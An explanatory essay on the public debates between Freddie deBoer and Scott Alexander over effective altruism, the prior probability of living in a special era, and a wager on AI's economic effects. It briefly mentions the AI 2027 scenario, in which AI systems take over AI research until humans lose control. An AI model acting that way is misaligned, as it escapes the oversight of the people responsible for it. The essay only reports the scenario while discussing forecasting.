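# Freddie deBoer and Scott Alexander on effective altruism, the importance of the present era, and AI

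## The two writers and the order of their posts

Freddie deBoer and Scott Alexander are American essayists who have argued with each other in public since late 2023. They began with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to find out how to do the most good. In 2024 they argued about whether anyone should expect to live through an exceptional period of history, and in 2026 about whether artificial intelligence will upend the economy within three years. Both publish on Substack for a general readership, and neither builds AI systems. In all three debates, they disagree about how far to trust a chain of reasoning when it leads to a conclusion most people find strange.

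### The two men

DeBoer is a former academic who writes mainly about education, mental illness and the politics of the left. His book *The Cult of Smart* (2020) argues that schools cannot bring every child to the same academic level, whatever reformers promise. He is just as suspicious of large promises about technology. In a February interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), he recalled an eminent geneticist assuring pupils at his school in 1998 that, thanks to the Human Genome Project, nobody would be working as a doctor a decade later. He thinks AI has some value and expects it to eliminate some jobs and to matter culturally, but he expects ordinary life to go on much as before. Similarly, in *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*, he applauds the people who prevent malaria and supply clean water but objects to the philosophy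 and the social scene that have grown up around them.

Alexander is a psychiatrist who started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in 2021. Both have been meeting places for the rationalists, a loose community interested in probability, errors of judgement and the future of AI. That community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, so he defends the movement from inside it. Years ago he took the Giving What We Can pledge to give away 10% of his income every year, and he admits in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* that he probably would not give much without it.

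Alexander is an amateur on AI who has worked with specialists. In 2025 he helped write *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over more and more of AI research until humans lose control of its progress. Other people did most of the forecasting. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, he said that the team had asked him to help with the writing, and that until then he had only written about AI as an outsider.

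That scenario is part of the reason deBoer later chose Alexander as an opponent. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes deBoer calling him "an AI enthusiast" and a signatory of the scenario. Neither label fits very well. Alexander co-wrote the scenario, though he expected events to move more slowly than it describes, and he is an enthusiast only in the sense that he thinks AI will be very powerful. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) puts the chance that AI ends in catastrophe at about 20% and nervously supports campaigns to pause its development.

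### The ideas they argue about

Effective altruism, or EA, is a philosophy and a community that took shape around 2010 among a group that included the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. It starts from the observation that charities differ enormously in what they achieve with the same money. The Centre for Effective Altruism, whose definition of EA deBoer quotes in order to attack it, holds that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others. If one charity prevents a death for every $5,000 it spends and another for every $500,000, a donor with $5,000 can save one life through the first or a hundredth of one through the second. The choice of charity then matters far more than whether the donor gives $5,000 or $6,000.

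Several organisations do the movement's practical work. GiveWell evaluates charities, Giving What We Can collects pledges, 80,000 Hours advises people on which careers do the most good, and AI Impacts tries to predict how advanced AI will develop. Besides poverty, the movement's members work on animal suffering and threats to humanity's survival, and deBoer directs most of his scorn at these last two causes.

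Utilitarianism is a much older doctrine. In the classic form that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill gave it, the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, and a stranger's well-being counts exactly as much as a neighbour's. Consequentialism is a broader family of views that judge acts by their results, without insisting that well-being is the only result that counts. DeBoer regards EA as a way to smuggle in utilitarianism, while Alexander asks only that donors use "something like consequentialist reasoning" when they compare charities. A Catholic who tithes, and who checks which malaria charity saves the most children before giving, could meet Alexander's standard while rejecting utilitarianism.

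Longtermism is the view that effects on people who will live in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. The usual argument for it is an expected-value calculation. Let *N* be the number of people who will ever live if humanity survives. A project that lowers the probability of extinction by Δ*p* then saves Δ*p* × *N* future lives in expectation. If *N* is 100 trillion, lowering the probability by one in a million saves 100 million lives in expectation, which is more than any programme of mosquito nets could save. The hard questions are whether anyone can estimate a Δ*p* that small, and whether people who may never exist have the same claim on us as people who are ill today.

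An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Asteroids, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI are the standard examples. DeBoer conflates this idea with longtermism, which he describes as a preference for future lives in theory and a fixation on apocalyptic AI in practice. His description fairly captures where many longtermists put their attention, but people can worry about existential risk without being longtermists. Someone who believes that an AI system could kill everybody in 2040 has reason enough to worry for children now in school.

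In its older sense, "singularity" refers to the moment when machines begin to design better machines, which design better ones again, until progress becomes too fast for anyone to foresee. In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Alexander (2024) uses a more modest definition from the economist Robin Hanson, an economic change as large as the Agricultural or the Industrial Revolution. Russell Standish, a reader on Alexander's side of the argument, objected to this definition after a subscriber forwarded the post to a mailing list. He replied that the present information revolution is already a change of that size, and that a singularity proper begins only when machines design and produce themselves. Hanson's definition is more practical for an argument about probabilities, since history offers two earlier cases to count and none for the older definition.

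AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do, but there is no agreed threshold for "most." In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. This definition only requires ability, so an AI system could meet it in a laboratory without affecting employment statistics until firms put it to work. DeBoer distrusts the term itself. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer complains that words like AGI and "the Singularity" have no scientific definition, which lets people change the criteria, so he wanted to bet on economic statistics instead.

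### Effective altruism after FTX

The first exchange came at a bad time for the movement. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been its most famous donor and said he had gone into finance to give the money away. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw deposits that the company no longer had. On 2 November 2023 a New York jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. EA lost a source of grants, but the damage to its reputation was worse, because it prided itself on careful thinking about money and consequences and had made a celebrity of someone who was taking his customers' savings. Later in November 2023, the board of OpenAI, which included members with ties to EA, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Critics blamed the movement for that as well.

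DeBoer traces the change of mood through one journalist, Dylan Matthews, who wrote an admiring introduction to EA and, only four months later, a second article expressing some regrets. DeBoer is less clear about how much the scandal itself matters. Near the start of his post, he writes that nobody needs Bankman-Fried's misdeeds to question EA. Later he calls the affair damning, arguing that the movement recruits people by offering them a chance to be celebrities and world-savers, and so is bound to attract frauds. If he is right about this, FTX is evidence against EA and not merely an embarrassment. But to establish the claim, he would have to show that EA produces more fraud than other movements with as much money, and he doesn't make that comparison.

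Alexander thought the backlash had gone too far. In his post *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, he argued that the movement had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, and that people should celebrate this instead of dwelling on Bankman-Fried and a few other failures. DeBoer had asked Alexander and the commentator Matthew Yglesias by name: why not keep the charitable work and drop everything else? Alexander responded to deBoer's post the day after his general defence.

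### The posts in order

| Date | Post | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023, after 2 November | deBoer, *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0* | Advocates of EA who present it as common sense, and commentators who thought the backlash too harsh |
| By 3 December 2023 | Alexander, *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* | Critics who judged the movement by Bankman-Fried and its other failures |
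| The next day | Alexander, *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games* | DeBoer's charge that what is good in EA is not particular to it |
| By 10 September 2024 | deBoer, *The Temporal Copernican Principle* | Writers and executives who expect momentous change in their own lifetimes, Alexander among them |
| 10 September 2024 | Alexander, *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* | DeBoer's estimate of how unlikely such a lifetime is |
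| By 18 February 2026 | deBoer, *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects Over the Next Three Years* | Predictions that AI is about to transform the economy |
| 11 June 2026 | Alexander, *My AI Opinions* | Someone's misreading of his views on AI |

DeBoer's first title includes "2.0" because he had rewritten an older post from scratch. The 2023 exchange was over quickly. A podcast had released a reading of Alexander's reply by 4 December, only about a month after the verdict.

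DeBoer wrote first each time, and he named Alexander in all three of his posts. The first named him as a defender of EA, and the second included him in a long list of people who overrate their own era. The third named him in its title and offered a wager in which deBoer would stake $5,000. Alexander answered the 2023 and 2024 posts at length and somewhat heatedly. In his second reply, he wrote that deBoer's argument contained mistakes "that a sophomore philosophy student would know better than to make".

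The third round went differently. According to TBPN Digest, deBoer said in his interview of 18 February 2026 that Alexander had balked at a three-year bet and proposed ten years, and that the two had not agreed on terms. Alexander published his own forecasts in June, but he does not mention deBoer and says he wrote the post because of a different dispute. The post is therefore good evidence of his beliefs about AI but not of his opinion of the bet.

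The three rounds rest on different kinds of evidence. The quarrel over EA is about how to define the movement and what its charities have achieved. The quarrel over the present era is about prior probabilities, the odds a person should give a claim before looking at the evidence specific to it, and both men draw those odds from the long run of human history. The wager depends on American economic statistics, to be read on 14 February 2029, the date deBoer chose.

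## Whether effective altruism adds anything: definitions and results

### DeBoer's argument

In a shell game, a street hustler slides three cups around a table, and the pea is never under the cup that the customer picks. DeBoer thinks something similar happens to people who ask what effective altruism is. Its advocates begin with a definition that nobody could oppose, but when he looks for the substance behind it, he finds causes that most people consider bizarre. His argument goes like this:

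1. EA's stated aim is to do good as effectively as possible. Everyone who sincerely tries to do good already has this aim, so it can't make EA a distinct philosophy.
2. EA's distinctive content must therefore be its unusual causes, such as apocalyptic AI and the suffering of insects and wild animals.
3. Those causes are foolish, and they draw money and attention away from people who need help now.
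4. We should therefore keep the malaria nets and the clean water and drop the movement.

DeBoer uses "philosophy" to mean a position that somebody could reject. The belief that private ownership and markets do the most good for the most people qualifies, and so does the belief that public ownership does. "Do good well" doesn't qualify, because nobody could reject it. His favourite example of effective altruism's unusual causes is a proposal to drive carnivores to extinction so that they stop killing their prey. He admits that he picks it because it sounds ludicrous, but he thinks this is fair because a movement that prizes novelty will keep rewarding its most extreme members.

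DeBoer had made much of this argument a year earlier, in a friendlier tone, in his 2022 post *Effective Altruism Has a Novelty Problem*. He said he had learned a lot from effective altruists about how charities work, and he predicted that the movement would mature once its members stopped using it to feel special, but by late 2023 he wanted them to leave it.

DeBoer also calls EA a Trojan horse for utilitarianism. He rejects utilitarianism because it seems to demand, for example, that a parent give their bread to two starving strangers instead of their own starving child, or that a witness lie in court to convict an innocent man if the conviction would stop a riot. In *My Brief Brief Against Utilitarianism*, another post from 2022, his main example was the rape of a woman in a persistent vegetative state. He argued that a consistent utilitarian could not condemn it, since she is not conscious.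 American Dreaming's *Freddie deBoer Is Wrong About Effective Altruism* answered that every moral system gives terrible advice in some cases, so deBoer needs to show that utilitarianism goes wrong more often than its rivals. He doesn't attempt that comparison in the 2023 post either.

Two of his other objections concern calculation. One, which he borrows from the writer Sam Atis, is that anyone who always maximises expected well-being will keep accepting gambles that eventually destroy everything. Suppose a gamble has a 51% chance of doubling all the well-being in the world and a 49% chance of ending it. Each round raises expected well-being by 2%, so a strict maximiser plays every time, but the chance that anything survives ten rounds is about 0.1%.

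DeBoer takes the other argument from the philosopher James Lenman, who says that we have no idea what our actions will cause in the very long run, so a rule to produce the most good gives us no guidance. This is a serious problem for longtermism, which depends on distant effects. But if deBoer accepted the argument in full, he would have no reason to applaud malaria prevention, because nobody knows what the surviving children will cause.

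Besides Bankman-Fried, he complains about a castle that effective altruists bought and the $10 million that William MacAskill spent on promoting a book, which could have paid for a lot of mosquito nets. At $5,000 per death prevented, the figure Alexander uses, that sum could have saved 2,000 people. This may well be a good reason to object to the spending, but an effective altruist would object for the same reason.

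### The 200,000 lives

Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, online at Astral Codex Ten by 29 November 2023, defends the movement by pointing to its results. He estimates that it has saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, and now saves about 50,000 more every year. He notes that ending all American gun deaths (20,000 a year), curing melanoma (8,000) and AIDS (13,000), and preventing an attack on the scale of 9/11 (3,000) would together save 44,000.

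The total comes from two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets, reports that it has prevented 185,000 deaths. Alexander credits all of them to EA because GiveWell directs about $90 million of the foundation's roughly $100 million in annual revenue. The second charity, Malaria Consortium, can prevent a death for $5,000 by GiveWell's estimate. EA donors have given it about $100 million a year for what he believes is several years, which works out to 20,000 lives a year. One year of that brings the sum to 205,000. Even if we credit EA with only 90% of the foundation's results, two years of Malaria Consortium bring it to 206,500, so he has not inflated the total by rounding.

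Alexander gets the annual figure by dividing the money GiveWell moved in the previous year by the cost of saving a life. At $5,000 each, 50,000 lives would cost $250 million. That is plausible, since GiveWell was directing roughly $500 million a year around that time, and some of it went to deworming and cash grants, which mostly help people in other ways. As a check, he notes that annual malaria deaths fell from about a million in 2000 to 600,000 in 2015, and estimates that EA's biggest year of funding accounts for about 10% of that drop. But EA's giving was heavily concentrated in the most recent years, after most of the decline, so the check shows only that his number is about the right size.

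A bigger weakness is that Alexander credits EA with anything it funded or did, without asking what would have happened otherwise. DeBoer's claim is that good charities don't need EA, and the Against Malaria Foundation dates from the mid-2000s, before the movement had a name. If half of the money would have reached equally good charities anyway, EA's share of the credit falls to 100,000 lives, which would still be an extraordinary achievement for a movement about ten years old. Nobody in the exchange offers a way to estimate how much of the money would have done so.

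Alexander's list includes much more than malaria work. He credits EA with getting farms to move 400 million chickens out of cages. The campaigners' figure was 800 million, but he halved it because not all the groups involved had ties to EA. On AI, he includes helping to found the company Anthropic and developing RLHF, a method of training AI systems on human judgements of their answers, which he describes as widely considered the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. Someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast might count both as harms.

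Some effective altruists noticed this kind of problem. Pablo (2023) shared Alexander's post, *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. A commenter called elifland agreed that EA had done some really good things but thought Alexander had not shown that its overall effect was positive. The commenter noted that most of the movement's leaders and most engaged members seem to rank threats to humanity's future above global health. By their standards, 200,000 lives is a small number, since it is 0.0025% of the eight billion people alive. If EA's influence on AI companies has raised the chance of human extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, it has cancelled out the malaria work, even before we count future generations. The lives saved are a good answer to critics who say that EA has only produced scandals, but they don't show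 whether its work on AI has helped.

### Whether everyone already agrees

In his direct reply, Alexander first addresses the claim that everybody already shares EA's aims. His definition of EA has three parts. The first is giving a fixed and considered share of your income to charity, traditionally 10%, or taking a job in a charitable field. The second is thinking about which charities matter most as hard as a hedge fund manager thinks about stocks, preferably with some rough arithmetic. The third is actually doing these things instead of writing essays about how obvious they are.

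He guesses that less than a tenth of people do the first, that less than a tenth of those do the second, and that less than a tenth of the people who would endorse both get as far as the third. Multiplying these gives fewer than one person in a thousand. He partly double-counts, because someone who gives 10% after careful research has already acted. Without the third step, the limit is one in a hundred, still far from everyone.

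The closest thing to a test of this guess comes from Lyman Stone, a critic of EA whom Alexander answers in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Stone On EA*. Stone used tax data to check whether effective altruists give more than other people. He found that people in San Francisco and Boston, where Google searches for effective altruism are most common, give only slightly more to charity than average.

This is weak evidence against Alexander, because a few thousand unusually generous people would barely change the average for a city of millions. City averages also don't show what share of people give 10% of their income, which is the figure his guess depends on.

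Alexander also distinguishes between holding a belief and acting on it. Everyone wants to end homelessness, but the members of a Coalition to End Homelessness near him presumably run shelters, raise money and talk to politicians. If they called themselves Homelessness Enders and invited him to join, he would face a real choice about how to live, even though he already shares their goal. A commenter on deBoer's post makes a similar point about medicine, saying that it seems obvious that doctors should use evidence to find out what works, but that this isn't that common in practice.

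I think deBoer's first step also fails for a reason found in his own post. He objects to the view that charitable money for the arts, culture and beauty is misspent, and he says that defunding public libraries to buy mosquito nets would imply a very reductive idea of human flourishing. So he rejects one of EA's central practices, comparing every cause on a single scale and funding whichever ranks highest. This practice isn't especially weird, and plenty of people disagree with it, so it passes his own test for a philosophy. He also can't easily maintain both that "do the most good" is a truism and that it is utilitarianism in disguise, because he and many others reject utilitarianism.

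Alexander seems to have noticed this in 2022. In a comment that appears to be his, the top one under deBoer's novelty post, he wrote that the biggest difference between EAs and ordinary people is "something like utilitarianism", and that talk of doing the *most* good isn't completely coherent without it. That answers the charge of banality, but it supports deBoer's Trojan horse argument. By 2023 Alexander was asking only for "something like consequentialist reasoning".

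The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *freddie deboer is wrong about effective altruism* (2023) that EA requires even less, only "beneficentrism", the view that helping others is important and that it is better to help them more effectively. A beneficentrist can feed their own child first and refuse to frame an innocent man, then use whatever they have left for charity as efficiently as they can. This seems to me the best answer to deBoer's examples of the bread and the riot. But it makes EA less distinctive, so the case that EA adds anything depends more on what Alexander says about practice.

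### What the Alcoholics Anonymous comparison can defend

Alexander's main argument about practice is that EA is a "social technology" for getting people to do what they already say they want to do. Many alcoholics want to stop drinking, and those who join Alcoholics Anonymous get meetings, companions and a routine that make it easier to stay sober. He thinks EA does the same for generosity, and he uses himself as the example. It never feels to him like the right time to give. When he donates an unexpected windfall, he tends to find an excuse to skip his usual end-of-year donation, and only the 10% pledge keeps him giving as much as he does. Every year he resolves to research neglected charities himself, remembers on 27 December that he hasn't, and usually gives to GiveWell's top-ranked charity.

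This testimony is persuasive, partly because it is unflattering, but it is harder to know how far it generalises. People who take a public pledge were probably already more generous than average, so even if they give more than others, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the pledge. Alexander also grants that religions and political groups have their own ways of getting people to do good, so EA may be useful without being unique.

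More importantly, the argument defends giving but not the choice of causes. A pledge works equally well whether the money goes to bed nets, AI research or an opera house. Alexander extends the idea to animals. He calls himself a terrible vegetarian who eats meat if it is in front of him, so he relies on EA friends who cook him meatballs made from Impossible Burger. But these friends are helping him act on a belief he already holds about animals, and they would help just as much if the belief were wrong.

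Alexander defends the unusual causes separately. He argues that people who calculate instead of relying on their feelings will find that, under many assumptions, preventing extinction does more good than preventing malaria. Other assumptions avoid this result, but he thinks anyone who has never felt tempted by it has not tried a serious analysis. He describes believers in AI risk who spend ten hours with a spreadsheet, give up, and donate to both kinds of charity. He says the people who complain to him that EA should stick to mosquito nets almost never donate to mosquito nets themselves. In his general defence of EA, he adds that the few people who care about neglected tropical diseases also worry about pandemics and superintelligent AI, because both concerns come from trying to work out logically what matters.

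The habits of people who complain about EA don't bear on whether AI charities do any good. The claim about shared reasoning is more relevant, and the two men disagree about what strange conclusions show. Alexander thinks we should expect unpopular results from people who think about causes carefully instead of following the news. DeBoer takes such results as a sign that the reasoning has failed. In his 2022 post he asks of the reasoning that leads to killing all carnivores, "of what use was the rule?" An absurd result is some evidence of a mistake, but the mistake may be in one assumption rather than the whole method, and deBoer doesn't look for it. His post contains almost no argument that AI is safe or that animal suffering is unimportant, and treats both claims as obvious.

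That matters because Alexander also replies that removing everything everyone agrees with from any movement leaves only the controversial parts, which many people will hate. This would be true of feminism or environmentalism. So sorting EA's ideas into the agreed and the disputed can't count against EA unless deBoer also shows that the disputed ones are wrong.

### Keeping the charities without the movement

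DeBoer proposes keeping the useful work and dropping the rest. Alexander responds by going through the movement's organisations and asking why anyone needs each one. He argues that nobody thinks GiveWell is redundant just because everyone approves of charity, and that people need a word for all these groups together because they share staff, conferences and sometimes money. He reminds deBoer that deBoer himself complained that left-wing activists object to every name anyone gives them, and argued that a group with a common programme should tell other people what to call it.

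Alexander admits that "effective altruism" refers to both a philosophy and a social circle. Bill Gates follows the philosophy but avoids the social circle, and Alexander leans towards counting him as an effective altruist. DeBoer similarly wants cities to build more housing but dislikes most YIMBYs ("yes in my backyard"), the activists who campaign for it. Alexander sympathises and says he has no solution.

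DeBoer is much less willing to treat the social circle as a side issue. In a comment under his post, evidently written by him, he says he is tired of readers telling him to ignore the weirdos, and answers, "They are the movement!" He says they will decide where it goes next, and that they want to put extinction risk ahead of poverty.

The evidence on this is mixed. In a 2022 comment that appears to be his, Alexander says that EA does 99 boring things for every crazy one. He notes that GiveWell's $500 million a year is more than a thousand times what he guesses anyone has ever spent on researching or discussing carnivore eradication (less than $500,000), but he chose the easiest example for his argument. Bentham's Bulldog puts about half of EA's spending in global health and around a third in longtermist causes, which is too much to call a fringe. If elifland is right about the leadership's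 priorities, deBoer has a better case about the movement's direction than about its budget.

Alexander's last reply is about direction, and he begins by worrying that he is a hypocrite. He wants people to judge EA by its great successes, yet he judges "wokeness" by its comparatively small failures, even though the wider anti-racist movement ended slavery and segregation. He answers that we should ask what a little *more* of a movement would do. Critics of today's anti-racists think that giving them more power would not free any more slaves and would make cancel culture worse. More support for EA, however, would still buy bed nets, and an extra net does almost as much good as it did in 2013. An extra AI safety researcher is worth less than in 2013 but is still valuable, because there are at most about a thousand in the world.

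This is a sensible test, but it doesn't clearly favour EA as a whole. A new donor who follows GiveWell's advice pays for more bed nets, but a new member who adopts the leaders' priorities may give money to AI research, and whether that is good depends on the argument about AI that neither man settles here. Alexander acknowledges part of this difficulty when he says he doesn't know exactly what an extra unit of power for EA would be. He makes the more modest recommendation that people who feel they aren't doing enough good should consider using EA's tools.

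In his comment, deBoer tells readers to break with EA "as an entity" and promote efficiency and evidence within existing charities. He never says whether those charities include GiveWell. If they do, the Against Malaria Foundation can keep its $90 million a year, and Alexander's figure of 200,000 lives saved doesn't count against deBoer's proposal. If they don't, deBoer has to explain who would replace the money, and he says only that the people doing the mundane work will keep doing it. Alexander shows that donors benefit from GiveWell and a pledge, but not that either depends on a movement that is also concerned with AI. One commenter on the 2022 post already does roughly what deBoer recommends. They take no part in EA's subculture and think about EA for about two hours a year, which they use to check that GiveWell is still the right place to send a third of their donations.

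## Whether the present era is special: prior probabilities

### The temporal Copernican principle

In cosmology, the Copernican principle holds that human beings have no privileged position in the universe. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer argues that commentators should treat history the same way, assuming that their own time is not particularly important and being extremely sceptical of anyone who says it is. He was responding to Yuval Noah Harari, a best-selling historian who thinks AI is about to bring the most consequential revolution in history.

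Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer supposes that they will last another 50,000. If Harari lives to 100, his life will cover a tiny part of those 300,000 years, so overlapping with the most important part would be a remarkable coincidence. DeBoer gives the fraction as 0.33%, but 100 divided by 300,000 is 0.033%, so he understates his case by a factor of ten. But an important period can last much longer than a life. If it lasted 1,000 years, a 100-year life would have about a 0.37% chance of overlapping with it.

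DeBoer also thinks we are bad judges of the question because we experience everything through our own consciousness, which makes it natural to feel that we and our times must be special. He thinks the popular charts of economic history, which are flat for 10,000 years and then almost vertical, hide a slowdown that began around 1970. In his view, electricity, plumbing, germ theory, flight and the other advances of 1830 to 1970 changed human life far more than the iPhone has.

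DeBoer accepts that special times are possible, but he calls the belief that we live in one an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He also predicts that people in 25, 50 or 500 years will almost certainly not see the 2020s as a turning point. That forecast needs more support than a rule for setting prior probabilities.

### Three ways to spread events over history

Alexander first checks the rule against the past. If disasters were equally likely in every century, the worst near-misses should be scattered over 300,000 years. But humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. The biggest climate shock, he says, is happening now. Both fall within deBoer's lifetime. Alexander jokes about these "three-in-a-thousand coincidences", but the correct figure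 is three in ten thousand, so he repeats the arithmetical error he has just corrected.

The nuclear example is the better of the two. Anyone who thinks the Cuban missile crisis was more dangerous only has to go back another 20 years or so. On climate, Alexander admits in a footnote that a larger change occurred about 130,000 years ago, though over several thousand years, so he claims only that today's is the biggest shock of the past few millennia. His general point doesn't need the climate example. Nobody could have built a nuclear weapon between 184,500 and 184,400 BC, so it makes no sense to give that century the same chance of a nuclear war as the twentieth.

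Alexander then distinguishes three kinds of event. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over time, so deBoer's 0.033% is correct for them. Great playwrights are spread evenly over people, so a century with more people is more likely to produce the greatest one. About 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive now. DeBoer cites this figure himself to show how small a share of humanity the present contains, but it is more than 200 times his 0.033%.

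Inventions, and the dangers they create, depend on how much technological and economic progress a period contains. Alexander therefore thinks that for nuclear weapons, global warming or a singularity, periods should be weighted by progress, and he tries several measures of it. One is world GDP, which, adjusted for inflation, was about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born and is about $120 trillion now. So $80 trillion of today's total, or 66%, was added during deBoer's life.

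Alexander thinks this exaggerates the importance of recent growth. Suppose that the Agricultural Revolution raised a harvest from 10 bushels to 100, and that a new tractor raises one from 10,000 to 10,100. The tractor adds more bushels, but nobody would call it the greater advance. He therefore prefers the logarithm of GDP, which gives every doubling the same weight. By this measure, he estimates that about 20% of all progress falls within deBoer's lifetime.

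To answer the objection about the slowdown, Alexander repeats the exercise with total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. Economists who believe in the slowdown usually cite this measure. He estimates by eye from a published chart that 35% of the absolute increase and 15% of the logarithmic increase came in deBoer's lifetime. He settles on 15% as the prior probability that the most exciting advance in history so far falls within that lifetime.

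Two singularities have already happened by Hanson's definition, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Alexander counts 15% for each, which gives him a prior of about 30% for such a change in one lifetime. As a rough check, he notes that the Industrial Revolution was only three or four lifetimes ago.

### Checking the 30%

Alexander doesn't show how he got 20% for the logarithm of GDP, but the figure implies a starting point. World GDP tripled in deBoer's lifetime. If one tripling is 20% of all logarithmic growth, the economy has tripled five times in total, growing 243-fold from about $0.5 trillion. By the usual historical estimates, the world economy was already about that size around 1500, so the 20% figure leaves out the Agricultural Revolution, one of the two events Alexander wants to count.

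A better starting point might be $10 billion, which is what ten million early farmers would produce if each lived on $1,000 a year. The economy has grown 12,000-fold from that level, and one tripling is about 12% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

The last step also contains a smaller mistake. Two events at 15% each give an *expected number* of 0.3 revolutions per lifetime, but the chance of at least one is a little lower, because some lifetimes would contain two. (Two coin tosses produce one head on average, but the chance of at least one head is 75%.) If revolutions arrive at random at this rate, the chance is about 26%.

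The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. Only the first row is Alexander's own calculation.

| Assumptions | Expected revolutions per lifetime | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of progress per lifetime, two past revolutions | 0.30 | 30%, by simple addition |
| The same, allowing for lifetimes with two | 0.30 | 26% |
| Growth since $10 billion, economy triples in a lifetime | 0.23 | 21% |
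| Growth since $10 billion, economy only doubles | 0.15 | 14% |

DeBoer's point about slowing growth applies to the last row. Alexander uses the growth that has already happened in deBoer's lifetime, but an estimate about the future depends on how much growth is still to come. If growth slows, the chance falls only from 21% to 14%. Alexander says his simplifications could change his results by a factor of two or three.

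A more serious problem is that technological revolutions cause growth. The Industrial Revolution produced much of the growth that followed it, so an era that comes after a revolution will look like a promising time for another one, whether or not it is. Two cases are also very few for estimating a rate. These are good reasons not to rely heavily on any number in the table. But even 14% is about 400 times deBoer's figure, and his calculation uses only calendar time, which is the wrong measure for events that depend on technology.

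### Why 7% is not the chance of an apocalypse

Alexander finds human extinction a harder case. If the world ended tomorrow, he says, 7% of all the people who ever lived would have been right to expect the end in their lifetimes. That is roughly the chance of being born in North America, so he thinks nobody should find it absurd to belong to the last generation.

But as he points out, this isn't the probability that the world will end in our lifetimes. The figure is 7% only if history stops now. If humanity eventually produces ten trillion people, the eight billion alive today will be less than 0.1% of the total, and none of them will have seen the end. To get a probability of extinction, we also need to know how likely each of these futures is.

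This is a question for anthropic reasoning, the study of what we can conclude from the fact that we exist at a particular time and place. Alexander suspects that the Carter doomsday argument could help, though he isn't sure of the details. The argument, which comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Suppose that total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A person's chance of being the 114-billionth human is a thousand times higher if the total is the smaller one. Someone who initially gave the smaller total a 1% chance should therefore raise it to about 91%.

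The astrophysicist Richard Gott's version gives a definite number without choosing between two populations. It assumes that we are equally likely to be at any point in the sequence of human births. If 114 billion people have been born so far and another 10 billion will be born in the next 75 years, the chance that humanity ends within that time is 10 divided by 124, or about 8%. Alexander does not make this calculation, but the result is close to his tentative prior of 7% for an apocalypse. He says in a footnote that he sometimes gets higher estimates when he tries the doomsday argument.

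The weak point is the assumption of a random draw. Nobody living today could have been born in the Stone Age or in the year 50,000, so it isn't clear why we should reason as if we could have been. Many philosophers also accept the "self-indication assumption", that your existence is evidence for a large population because a large population has more places for you to fill. This exactly cancels Carter's shift towards early extinction, so anyone who accepts it is left with their original beliefs about the future. The 8% therefore depends on a disputed principle, and Alexander is right to be unsure of his 7%.

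### The hinge of history

Alexander accuses deBoer of reinventing anthropic reasoning badly. He says that hundreds of academics have written about the subject without concluding that it disproves the singularity, and that Nick Bostrom, probably the leading expert on anthropic reasoning, helped to found the modern singularity movement. But MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, had already published a much more careful argument of deBoer's kind. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) examines the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that humanity is passing through its most dangerous and decisive period.

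MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of money or effort directly at that time, instead of investing it for later. He considers the hypothesis that we are among the very most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live. If there are a hundred trillion people to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy, the probability is far lower.

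Evidence can overcome a low prior, but MacAskill thinks it would have to be extraordinarily strong. To raise the probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about ten million times more likely if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. He estimates that a randomised trial with a barely significant result gives a ratio of about three. Arguments about future AI are informal and rest on little data, and he sees no reason to give them much more weight than the trial.

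He also explains why a suspicion of bias matters. Every sequence of cards from a shuffled pack is equally unlikely, but if someone deals all four suits in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled the pack, because that would explain the result much better. Similarly, if an argument leads us to conclude that we are the most important people in history, poor reasoning is often a better explanation than the truth of the conclusion. As an example of our tendency to overrate the present, MacAskill cites Li Si, an adviser to the state of Qin more than 2,000 years ago, who told his ruler that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, which was momentous, but few people today would call it the most important event in human history.

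His colleague Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill has changed the question. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it, but MacAskill's hypothesis assumes that it will. If we allow for both possibilities, the prior is much higher. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion more will follow. The correct method is to work out the chance of being among the million most influential people in each case, then average the two chances, weighted by how likely each case is. In the short future, the chance is one in 7,700, which contributes a tenth of that, or one in 77,000, to the average. This is more than ten trillion times the answer we would get by dividing a million by the average population, which is about one in a million trillion.

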